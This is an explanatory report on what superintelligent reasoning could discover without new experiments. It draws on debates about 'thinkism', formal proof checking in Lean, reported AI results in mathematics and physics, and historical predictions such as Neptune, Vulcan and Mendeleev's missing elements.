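# Scientific discovery from theory alone: what superintelligent reasoning could find without new experiments

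## What it means to discover something from theory alone

Some scientific discoveries come from reasoning and calculation, without any new experiment. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about how much more a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field, including science, could discover this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *That Alien Message* (2008), claims that such a mind, watching through a webcam, would have general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity) among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. Kevin Kelly, in *Thinkism* (2008), claims that no amount of thinking will be enough to discover how a cell ages. Taken literally, both could be right, because a mind can have a hypothesis without knowing whether it is true. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "discover" and "alone".

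The definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Computing Machinery and Knowledge* (2020) quotes him as requiring superiority "in virtually all domains of interest". A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it beats everyone only at arithmetic. A superintelligence would be better than the best accountant at household accounts and better than the best doctor at diagnosis. The definition doesn't specify what such a mind has seen or whether it has a laboratory, and Kelly's case depends on both.

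### Kelly's argument and a reply

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, was attacking a particular story about the "Singularity", a supposed point at which self-improving machines solve all technical problems in quick succession. In the version he quotes, a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, and a few hours later it has worked out how artificial proteins fold. It emails orders to laboratories that make proteins on demand, and two days later it has a set that assembles itself into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appears. He thinks the story rests on confusing intelligence with work. He calls this confusion "thinkism", the belief that solving a problem only takes thinking about it smartly enough.

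He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, because it doesn't contain enough data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, which smashes particles together so that physicists can study the debris. He also argues that experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. A simulated cell can run faster, but researchers still have to wait for real cells to check whether the simulation is right.

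These two considerations support conclusions of different strength, because slow experiments only delay a discovery, while missing data would block it for good. Kelly grants that a super AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. His main conclusion is that this would not bring a flood of discoveries within a day or a year, and the slowness of experiments is almost enough to support it. His claim that "no amount" of thinking would be enough is much stronger, and he supports it with examples rather than a real argument. He asserts, for instance, that everything already published on ageing would not contain the answer, even if a far better reader read it all together. He may well be right, but someone would have to show it case by case. His shorter restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds imagination, experience and perseverance to what is needed besides intelligence,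 but does not supply the missing argument.

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog reply to Kelly, divides the dispute into the questions of how hard it is for a given mind to reach a given conclusion from given data, and whether experiments can run faster than people are used to. On the first question, it lists things people could have found long before they did. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had all the technology for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator of about 100 BC with some thirty bronze gears, was unmatched for more than 1,400 years. These cases are decent evidence that available knowledge can go unused for centuries, but weaker evidence that thought alone would have been enough, since anyone who had the idea of a balloon would still have had to build a few and learn from the ones that failed.

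The same essay suggests that breakthroughs may need less data than people suppose, citing a study in which half of the respondents recognised a portrait of Napoleon that measured six pixels by seven, about 168 bits of information. But the respondents already knew Napoleon's face. Those 168 bits could pick out one face among the many they remembered, but could not have taught anyone what he looked like. A small amount of data can select among hypotheses that a mind already holds, so the question becomes where those hypotheses came from.

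*Think Twice* makes the stronger argument about speed. Experimenters can run each trial faster, learn more from it, run many at once and choose the most useful ones. One machine it describes tests 1,536 compounds in a single automated cycle, using 23 nanolitres of each, and the essay suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that running experiments in parallel has a limit because knowledge accumulates sequentially, and often nobody can design the next experiment before seeing the results of the last. Even so, "calendar time" looks much more flexible than Kelly allowed.

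But all of this supports doing experiments faster, not doing without them. *Think Twice* concedes that scientific progress requires experiments and that physical tests will have to verify a superintelligence's models. The two essays therefore agree that thinking is not enough, but they differ over how many experiments a much better thinker would need and how soon it could get the results.

One reader of Kelly's newsletter objected that economists, biologists and astrophysicists already work with detailed digital models of the world, and that once a model includes enough of reality, experimenting on it *is* thinking. That seems right, and it is why simulation counts as theory. But a simulation only works out the consequences of the rules its programmers gave it. If they left out a process in the cell because nobody had found it yet, running the simulation more times won't reveal it.

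### Conjecture, derivation and confirmation

A discovery has three stages. Someone proposes what might be true (conjecture), works out what would follow if it were (derivation), and checks the result against the world (confirmation). The 2026 paper *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* draws on the philosopher Karl Popper for a similar scheme, in which research alternates between conjecture, refutation and iteration. This report treats derivation as a separate stage because nobody can test a hypothesis without knowing what it implies, and because a reasoner without a laboratory is strongest at this stage.

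Conjectures come from two kinds of inference. Induction generalises a rule from many observed cases. If the bus has been late every Monday this year, we might infer that Monday buses run late. Abduction proposes a new cause or principle that would explain what is observed. If there is water on the kitchen floor, we might infer that a pipe under the sink is leaking. Abduction is the more speculative of the two because nobody has seen the leak. Theory can supply any number of conjectures, but several may fit the evidence equally well, which philosophers call underdetermination. The water could also have come from a bucket that someone knocked over. A cleverer reasoner will think of better explanations for the water, but also more of them.

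Derivation uses deduction to find what must be true if the premises are true. If every shop in the arcade shuts at six and the bakery is in the arcade, the bakery shuts at six. Calculation and simulation are also forms of derivation. This stage requires no observation, but it can still be hard. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, counts an "intellectual barrier" among the obstacles that even a superintelligence would face. His example is the class of NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. A consequence may follow from known laws but be impossible to derive in practice because the calculation is too long.

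Theory alone usually cannot confirm a claim. Mathematics is the clear exception, since a proof is all the confirmation a theorem needs. In other fields, the strength of confirmation depends a good deal on when the evidence arrived. A prediction is derived from a theory before anyone has observed the outcome, as when a driver says on Monday that the car battery will be dead by Friday. A postdiction explains something already observed, as when the car will not start on Friday and the driver then blames the battery. People rightly trust the prediction more, since the driver could have fitted the postdiction to the facts. Yet a postdiction can still strongly support a theory if nobody adjusted the theory to obtain it, so a reasoner with only old data has some way to check its conclusions. Neither this check nor a new experiment gives certainty. In Popper's view, no test proves a hypothesis true,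 and "confirmed" means only that the hypothesis has survived a test it could have failed.

Sorting claims by stage clarifies some familiar examples. Economist Writing Every Day's *Will LLMs get us the Missing Data for Solving Physics?* (2025) gives a recent version of Kelly's collider argument. It cites the physicist Brian Greene as saying that a test of string theory, the proposal that all matter breaks down into vibrating strings, would take a particle accelerator as big as a galaxy. The need for such a machine is a serious obstacle to confirming the theory, but human physicists were able to conjecture it without one.

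### Four grades of "alone"

The strictest reading of "alone" allows no data at all. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) defends the possibility of a "pure thinker", a mind without senses. Such a mind would most naturally think about mathematics, though according to the essay, even geometry raises difficult questions about spatial thinking. A language model is very different from a pure thinker because it has learned from a large share of what people have written.

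A looser reading allows existing data only, and this is what "theory alone" means unless someone says otherwise: reasoning, calculation and simulation that may draw on every measurement on record, with no new experiment or observation. How much that permits depends on what the record holds. It may hold more than its readers have noticed. Nielsen once wrote that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have thought its way to nuclear weapons. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that the Sun was enough to make very large explosions a live possibility, since nobody at the time could explain what powered it. (A live possibility is a conjecture, of course, and a long way from a bomb.)

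The existing record may also lack a fact that the discovery requires. A contingent fact is one that the known laws allow but do not fix, so someone has to observe it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of a man who says that he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence could tell the sex of the third from that sentence, though it might if it also had his photographs. A discovery that depends on contingent facts can therefore still come from theory alone if someone has already recorded them.

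An even looser definition allows new passive observation, so the reasoner may point a telescope or a camera but may not touch anything. Yudkowsky's webcam example fits here. This definition still excludes intervention, meaning an experiment that sets a variable instead of only watching it. For example, noticing that a lamp flickers whenever the fridge starts is an observation, while unplugging the fridge to see whether the flicker stops is an intervention.

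The loosest grade permits new experiments, but only to confirm what the reasoner has already worked out. The mail-order proteins in the Singularity story are of this kind, because the AI designs them by reasoning alone and the laboratories only build them. Kelly objects most sharply to this grade. He says experiments are needed to form the correct hypothesis in the first place, so they cannot all wait until the end. The grade is also unstable, because if an experiment doesn't come out as expected, the reasoner has learned something new from the world and has to revise its thinking.

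The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used recorded irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet had to be. Astronomers in Berlin then pointed a telescope at that part of the sky and found Neptune. Le Verrier could not have made the calculation without existing data, but those data gave him only a position, and it took one new passive observation to complete the discovery.

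### What there is to discover

Kelly moves between ageing cells, fusion reactors and subatomic particles as though one verdict covered them all. The stages and grades combine differently for different targets, and five kinds need separate judgement:

- Theorems, where proof does the confirming and the obstacle is the difficulty of the reasoning.
- Consequences of known laws, such as an unseen planet or the properties of a molecule. Deduction can reach these if the calculation is feasible and the starting facts are on record, and the answer is as trustworthy as the laws that went in.
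- New laws, which take abduction. Existing data may leave several candidates standing, and the measurement that would separate them may be one that nobody can yet make.
- Working devices. A fusion reactor has to run, and a design can obey every known law and still fail on some detail of the materials that the designer did not know.
- Facts about particular systems such as cells, which are contingent through and through. Nielsen argues that even a perfect theory of everything, with unlimited computing power, would not reveal that human beings contain DNA. At most it would show that such a molecule was possible.

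## Results that follow by proof or derivation

Theory alone can get furthest in mathematics, because mathematicians choose their own premises. In chess, a bishop moves only diagonally, so a bishop that starts on a white square can never reach a black one. Nobody has to watch any games to confirm this. Similarly, mathematicians start from a short list of axioms, which they accept without proof, and anything they correctly derive from the axioms needs no further confirmation.

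In mathematics, evidence short of a proof doesn't settle a question. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points on one particular line. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that this "Riemann hypothesis" was true, and that hundreds of papers and books explore its consequences. They still considered it unsolved because nobody could prove it.

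AI systems have made it harder to check whether proofs are correct. In First Proof, a challenge built on unpublished research problems, the models together solved about eight problems in the first round. The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that they also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some of the bad proofs cited a known theorem as if it were stronger than it is, and others had the crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

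### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. Someone first writes the theorem in Lean, using definitions that mostly come from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. For a long proof, the team draws up a "blueprint" that lists the intermediate statements and shows how they depend on one another. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem in which software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could each prove one of these statements. A language model can do the same job. Lean turns each argument into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the earlier ones. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, regardless of who wrote it.

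Formal proofs are longer than the versions people write, and mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the "de Bruijn factor". A writer at the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suspects that this factor is very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few of the field's theorems exist in Lean.

A Lean file can pass the kernel without proving the result in its title. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains how. The author may have assumed the hard part by adding an extra axiom, or the file may contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which lets everything that depends on that proof pass too. Both are fairly easy to catch, since one command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on.

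It is harder to tell whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Lean defines subtraction on the whole numbers from zero upwards so that 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone could therefore "prove" that no bank account ever goes below zero, and the kernel would accept it. The mistake is in the translation from ordinary language into Lean, which a person has to read and judge. Settling the statement in advance helps. Users in the Lean community chat recommend stating the theorem in a separate challenge file, so that a tool called Comparator can check a claimed proof against it.

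### What AI systems have proved

AI systems have improved at research mathematics very quickly. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between those dates, Epoch corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections could not account for most of a rise that large.

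Open problems are a better test of discovery than benchmark problems, whose answers are already known, but the numbers are harder to interpret. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the manuscripts it judged significant enough, and the independent panel of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed them.

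OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Within a day, on 7 October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, so more than half still depended on human readers to check them.

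Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show that the result is new, either. When OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* earlier in 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs can still be correct, but they are weaker evidence of what a model can discover by itself.

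The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for nearly 90 years whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its model had settled the question, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. A smooth flow can break down, as the proof's title, *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes*, indicates. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI on physics problems, lists this among the problems that AI agents have solved and cites a formal proof that OpenAI released with the announcement. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result. The citation by physicists is some evidence that OpenAI's proof is correct, but it is weaker evidence than the public certification that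 another proof received the same week.

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day as the Navier–Stokes result, after about six weeks of work with Anthropic's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the full problem, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced" him by the end. The method builds on Stepanov's proof of a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. That proof relies on repeated zeros, which have no obvious counterpart in the whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating the repetition with a chain of transformations called theta lifts, about √X of them for a sum of length X over the primes.

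He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib took a day to check them. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Several independently written programs also checked the reasoning, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

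The remaining question was whether the formal statement matched the Riemann hypothesis. In bdnews24's *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99 percent, but cautioned that the verification had to show that Alpöge had proved the intended hypothesis. Neither Alpöge nor Claude had to write the statement, because Loeffler and Stoll had already added it to Mathlib in a project that also proved a classical theorem about primes, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement. The joint certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge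 also claims a generalised version for a wider family of functions.

The mathematical question therefore appears to be settled, but the Clay Mathematics Institute has yet to decide whether an AI-assisted proof qualifies for its million-dollar prize. Its rules also require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Checking a proof doesn't ensure that anyone understands it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes proofs as valuable for the understanding they give as well as for their certainty, and nobody yet fully understands this one, including Alpöge. A superintelligence could often leave people knowing that something is true without knowing why.

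### A derivation about gluons

Theoretical physicists also derive results, but they start from proposed laws of nature. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) credits two OpenAI models with its central formula. The formula concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, and their "amplitudes", which give the probability that particular particles will collide and produce particular others.

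A gluon has plus or minus helicity, depending on whether it spins with or against its direction of travel. Physicists often presumed that when one gluon is minus and all the others are plus, the amplitude is zero at "tree level", the simplest level of approximation. They relied on a counting argument. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation, and physicists can normally choose a description in which all the polarisations are perpendicular to one another. For the amplitude to be nonzero, each polarisation would then have to pair with a momentum, but the formula contains at most n − 2 momenta, which is too few.

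The argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular "half-collinear" way, because the polarisations in the description it uses become infinite. The amplitude may then be nonzero. This alignment is impossible in ordinary spacetime and requires complex-valued momenta or "Klein space", which has two dimensions of time and two of space.

Alfredo Guevara had worked out an expression for these amplitudes, but it was very complicated. With six gluons it already had 32 terms. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* tells how the physicists gave it to an earlier version of ChatGPT, which "just fumbled", in the words of his colleague Andrew Strominger. The paper then concentrates on a special case in which one minus gluon decays into all the others. There the expressions for three, four, five and six gluons shrink to short products. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula that extends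 the pattern to any number n:

A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

Each s and t is +1 or −1. The sign sₘ depends on how the momentum of gluon m lies relative to that of the next gluon, and tₘ depends on how the momentum of gluon 1 lies relative to the combined momentum of gluons 2 to m. If the two signs in any bracket differ, that bracket is zero and so is the whole amplitude. Otherwise the amplitude is +1 or −1. For six gluons, four brackets replace the 32 terms.

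The formula was generalized from a few calculated cases, and such patterns can fail at the next one. An internal OpenAI model then ran for 12 hours and produced a proof. The amplitudes obey a recursion, a rule that builds each one from smaller terms. In the decay case, all the terms but one are zero because each of the others has at least one factor that must be zero. Rewriting the remaining term using signs gives the formula.

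The physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand. They used the Berends–Giele recursion, an established method that gives the same answer as adding up every possible process. They also checked that the formula obeys several rules required of any such amplitude, including Weinberg's soft theorem, which specifies how the amplitude must simplify to the one for the remaining gluons as one gluon's energy shrinks to zero.

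Alex Lupsasca, a co-author who works for OpenAI, calls the result "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". That seems generous, since people chose the problem, suspected that the usual answer was wrong and derived the long expressions. But they had been stuck on guessing the formula and proving it, and Strominger says that without the models they might have found a trick the next day or never. The same authors soon followed with *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), which applies the same loophole to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

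### Tests on physics problems

Until recently, low benchmark scores suggested that models were bad at this kind of derivation. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, blame the benchmarks. Their team at Yale asked physicists to review six of them, correct the grading, and repair or drop flawed questions. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over several attempts at each question, rose sharply on the three benchmarks that experts had written from scratch:

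| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

The reviewers examined 250 questions from four of the benchmarks on which the graders had rejected the model's answers, and found only 12 genuine errors. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was √6P/18, which is the same number. Another question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

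The corrected scores on those four benchmarks, which include HLE-Physics, may be somewhat too high. The reviewers looked only at questions that the model had apparently failed on every attempt, so they would have missed wrong answers that a grader had accepted. The CritPt figure doesn't have this problem, because they reviewed 56 of its 70 questions regardless of how the model had done. One of the model's real errors was on a question about an exploding projectile. It applied a valid rule about the fragments' centre of mass to the places where they landed, but the rule doesn't hold there if the fragments land at different times, as they could in this question.

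Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for 50 unpublished problems instead of using old benchmarks. Each problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under three dollars. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 46. The *New York Times* reported the result in late November, as Omni's *Först matematiken* shows.

Astra's score first looked closer to 90%. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* reports that when the organisers gave Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it pointed to subtle mistakes in the solutions instead. The experts checked and found that Astra was right in every one of these cases. It still solved 46 problems without internet access, which suggests that it has memorised much of the physics literature. The organisers ran the test only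 once per model, and some contributors had used AI to work out their answers, so a difference of a few problems means little.

The problem that Astra failed gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, the reverse of the other problems. Discovering new laws requires reasoning from results back to a law, so the failure is suggestive, but it was a single question and its wording was something of a trick.

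Chandra and colleagues call the other problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist adapts a known technique to a new case. Someone has already chosen the theory, found a question worth asking and turned it into a calculation. Models do much worse when the problem is open. Ansari and colleagues tried the kind of AI agents that had succeeded in mathematics on several open problems in theoretical physics, and fully solved none. On *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a set of 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, Astra's solve rate was 14.0%, which is far below 98% but still remarkable for such problems. However, the judges were other AI models with no reference solutions.

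None of these tests requires a model to come up with its own theory. Researchers study that ability with knowledge-cutoff models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date.

### What a derivation leaves open

A derivation shows what a theory implies, but the theory may be false. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that a mathematically consistent theory can describe a universe that isn't ours. The gluon formula is nearly an example, since it is a sound result about a spacetime with an extra dimension of time.

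A blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations would mean that the speed of the fluid grows without limit in a finite time. Nobody expects real water to do this. The equations treat water as a continuous substance and ignore its molecules, so they would stop describing real water near a blow-up. A proof can therefore show that a theory must fail somewhere, but it doesn't supply a better theory.

The *New York Times* article, which United Daily News' *AI Has Upended Math. Is Physics Next?* reprints in part, goes further. It claims that neither people nor AI models can make significant breakthroughs in physics through thinking alone, because competing theories fit the known results and only new data can separate them. This is a good argument about new theories but a less convincing one about the consequences of old ones. As Guevara and colleagues note, calculations from the Standard Model, the accepted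 theory of particles, agree with experiment to 14 decimal places. Anyone who correctly derives a new consequence from laws like these has good reason to believe it before anyone tests it. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote his November 2026 preprint on quantum gravity with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. The preprint has no such support because its premises are new, so the theory could be wrong even if all its algebra is right.

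## Predicting unseen planets and particles from accepted laws

Scientists predicted the existence of a planet, several chemical elements and a number of particles before anyone had identified them. They start with a law they trust and find either an observation that doesn't fit it or a gap in a pattern. They then suppose that an unseen object is responsible, calculate one of its properties, and search for something with that property.

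People reason in much the same way about a high electricity bill. If the kitchen appliances can't account for the total, perhaps someone left a heater on in the loft. The size of the excess shows roughly how powerful the heater must be, and someone can go up and look. But the meter could also be faulty. Similarly, when an observation conflicts with a law, there may be an unseen object or the law may be wrong. Le Verrier faced this choice twice and chose the unseen object both times.

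### Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Astronomers later found 17 earlier records of it by observers who had taken it for a star. No single orbit would fit both the old positions and the new ones (Krajnović 2016, *The contrivance of Neptune*). The gap between the predicted and observed positions grew until about 1800, shrank in the 1820s, almost vanished around 1830 and was larger than ever by the 1840s.

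Astronomers had several explanations for why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled the tables of its motion, blamed the old observations, but new ones soon disagreed with his tables as well. A collision with a comet would have changed the orbit once, but the orbit kept changing. Neither a massive moon nor a resisting medium in space fit a century of data. The remaining possibilities were that gravity worked differently so far from the Sun or that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law.

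He then had to solve an inverse problem, working backwards from the disturbance to the planet that caused it. Four of the seven unknowns described the orbit Uranus would have followed without the new planet's pull, which nobody had ever seen. The data also couldn't separate the new planet's mass from its distance, because a heavy planet far away pulls about as hard as a lighter one nearby. Le Verrier therefore took an initial distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern with no theory behind it. The rule gives each planet's distance from the Sun as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ times the Earth's distance (AU). Uranus fits with n = 6, so he started the next planet at n = 7, or nearly 39 AU. He then adjusted its orbit until the calculated positions of Uranus matched the observed ones as closely as possible. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) puts his surviving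 calculations at about 1,300 manuscript pages.

On 31 August 1846 Le Verrier announced that the planet was at a longitude of 325°58′. He wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin on 18 September, and the letter arrived on the 23rd. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, looked for an object with a visible disc but found none. D'Arrest suggested comparing the sky with a new star chart, and soon after midnight they found a star that was not on it. The next night it had moved. Its longitude was 326°57′, so Le Verrier's prediction was wrong by just under one degree, about twice the width of the full Moon.

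He was much further out about the orbit:

| | Le Verrier's planet | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun | 36.2 AU | 30.1 AU |
| Time to go round the Sun | 217 years | 165 years |
| Mass, as a share of the Sun's | 0.00011 | 0.00005 |

The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident" because of these errors. He argued that Neptune was not what had disturbed Uranus, but dropped this claim after calculating Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon. Krajnović also thinks the prediction was sound, and the physics supports him. Uranus moves faster than Neptune and overtook it in 1822, so Neptune pulled Uranus forwards before then and back afterwards. The timing of this change shows the unseen planet's direction even if its assumed distance is wrong. Le Verrier's predicted orbit was also oval enough to put the planet about 33 AU from the Sun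 in the 1840s, close to Neptune's true distance. He was lucky in his timing, because his prediction would have been considerably worse for a later date.

Le Verrier then returned to Mercury. Its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, slowly shifts around the Sun. The pull of the known planets explains most of this movement but leaves about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree, unexplained. In 1859 he proposed that a planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, was circling inside Mercury's orbit. The same year an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing such a planet, and the press named it Vulcan.

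*Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) gives Le Verrier's figures for Vulcan: a distance of 0.14 AU, an orbit tilted by about 12° and a mass one-seventeenth of Mercury's. Many reported observations seemed to support the prediction. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions a list of supposed sightings of such bodies crossing the Sun, dating from 1761 to 1865. But nobody could find Vulcan again. Early in the twentieth century Charles Perrine photographed the sky around the Sun during eclipses and found no planet. *A Search for Vulcanoids with the STEREO Heliospheric Imager* (2013) quotes his conclusion that the cause of Mercury's anomalous motion "must be sought elsewhere". In 1915 Albert Einstein showed with general relativity that the cause was an error in Newton's law of gravity.

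### What a better reasoner could have known

A better reasoner might have found Neptune without a telescope, because astronomers had already recorded it. The French astronomer Lalande noted its position on 8 and 10 May 1795, but marked the observation as doubtful because the "star" seemed to have moved. Sears Cook Walker found this entry only after Neptune's discovery, by tracing the planet's orbit back in time. Le Verrier's calculated orbit would have been several degrees off for 1795, so he would have had to search widely, but a patient reader could have looked for any star that moved between two nights. James Challis missed a similar chance. He recorded Neptune on 4 and 12 August 1846 while searching for it, but he stopped comparing the two nights at star 39, and Neptune was number 49 on the second list.

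The same reasoner would also have had good grounds for preferring an unseen planet to a new law of gravity. If gravity simply weakened differently at great distances, it would be hard to explain why Uranus ran ahead of its predicted position for decades and then fell behind. An unseen planet could explain both, because it would have pulled Uranus forward until Uranus overtook it and backward afterward.

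The evidence for Vulcan was much poorer. It was a single number, the 43 arcseconds, and a planet, a belt of asteroids, a slightly flattened Sun or a change to Newton's law could each be adjusted to produce it, which makes this a simple case of underdetermination. Astronomers could also have checked the planet against what they already knew. A body of one-seventeenth of Mercury's mass at 0.14 AU would move Mercury's perihelion by less than one arcsecond a century. To produce all 43, a single planet at that distance would need nearly four times Mercury's mass, and observers should have noticed something that large during an eclipse. Even a small Vulcan should have crossed the face of the Sun once or twice in an average year. The German astronomer Heinrich Schwabe had watched the Sun for such a planet on almost every clear day since 1826, and his observations revealed the sunspot cycle but no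 planet.

Another check, harder to make at the time, was to look for Vulcan's effects on the orbits of Venus, Earth and Mars. *And if Vulcan was a primordial black hole of planetary-mass?* (2025) calculates that these effects would differ from those of general relativity by at least a factor of two. But its calculations also show how difficult it is to measure the movement of Venus's perihelion accurately, and its author still does not rule Vulcan out.

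I expect a careful reasoner in 1860 would have trusted the prediction of Neptune far more than that of Vulcan. But ruling out Vulcan would not have shown what was wrong with Newton's law of gravity.

### Gaps in a pattern

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev worked from a pattern rather than a law of motion. He arranged the known elements by atomic weight and found that similar chemical properties recurred at regular intervals. In 1871 he predicted elements to fill some of the gaps in this arrangement. Stewart (2018), in *Mendeleev's predictions*, explains that Mendeleev worked out the properties of a missing element from those of its neighbours.

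Dmitri Mendeleev described three undiscovered elements in detail, and chemists found all of them within 15 years. He expected one, which he called "eka-silicon", to have an atomic weight of 72 and a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. This element, now called germanium, was discovered in 1886 and has an atomic weight of 72.6 and a density of 5.3. Five of his briefer predictions also came true, including the elements now called technetium and polonium.

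Five of Mendeleev's other predictions failed. His table had a long, nearly empty stretch after barium, and he assumed that ordinary columns of elements continued through it. The stretch belongs to the lanthanides, a series of metals so alike that they don't fit the columns. His "eka-iodine", with an atomic weight of 170, would have been a relative of iodine, but the elements near that weight are metals. Late in life he added two elements lighter than hydrogen, the ether, which was supposed to carry light, and "coronium", which was meant to explain a green line in the light of the Sun's outer atmosphere. The line comes from iron that has lost many of its electrons.

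The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri counted eight successes and seven failures among Mendeleev's predictions of new elements, and called the result unimpressive. Stewart objects that the five failures after barium repeat one mistake, and that the other two, both light elements, had nothing to do with the periodic table. This seems fair, but the eight successes also came largely from one insight, so it isn't obvious that they should be counted separately if the five failures are not.

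By the end of Mendeleev's life, better reasoning was enough to correct the lanthanide mistake without new experiments. In 1905 Alfred Werner used existing information to move the lanthanides out of the main table and into a row of their own.

Particle physicists filled a similar gap in 1964. They had found nine short-lived particles that seemed to belong to a family of ten. Four had a mass of about 1,238 MeV (physicists measure mass in units of energy, and a proton is 938 MeV), three were at 1,385 and two at 1,532. Each group was 147 MeV heavier than the one before and had one particle fewer, so the missing tenth particle should have a mass of about 1,679 MeV. Murray Gell-Mann and Yuval Ne'eman's theory also predicted that it would have an electric charge of −1 and a "strangeness", another quantity that physicists track in collisions, of −3.

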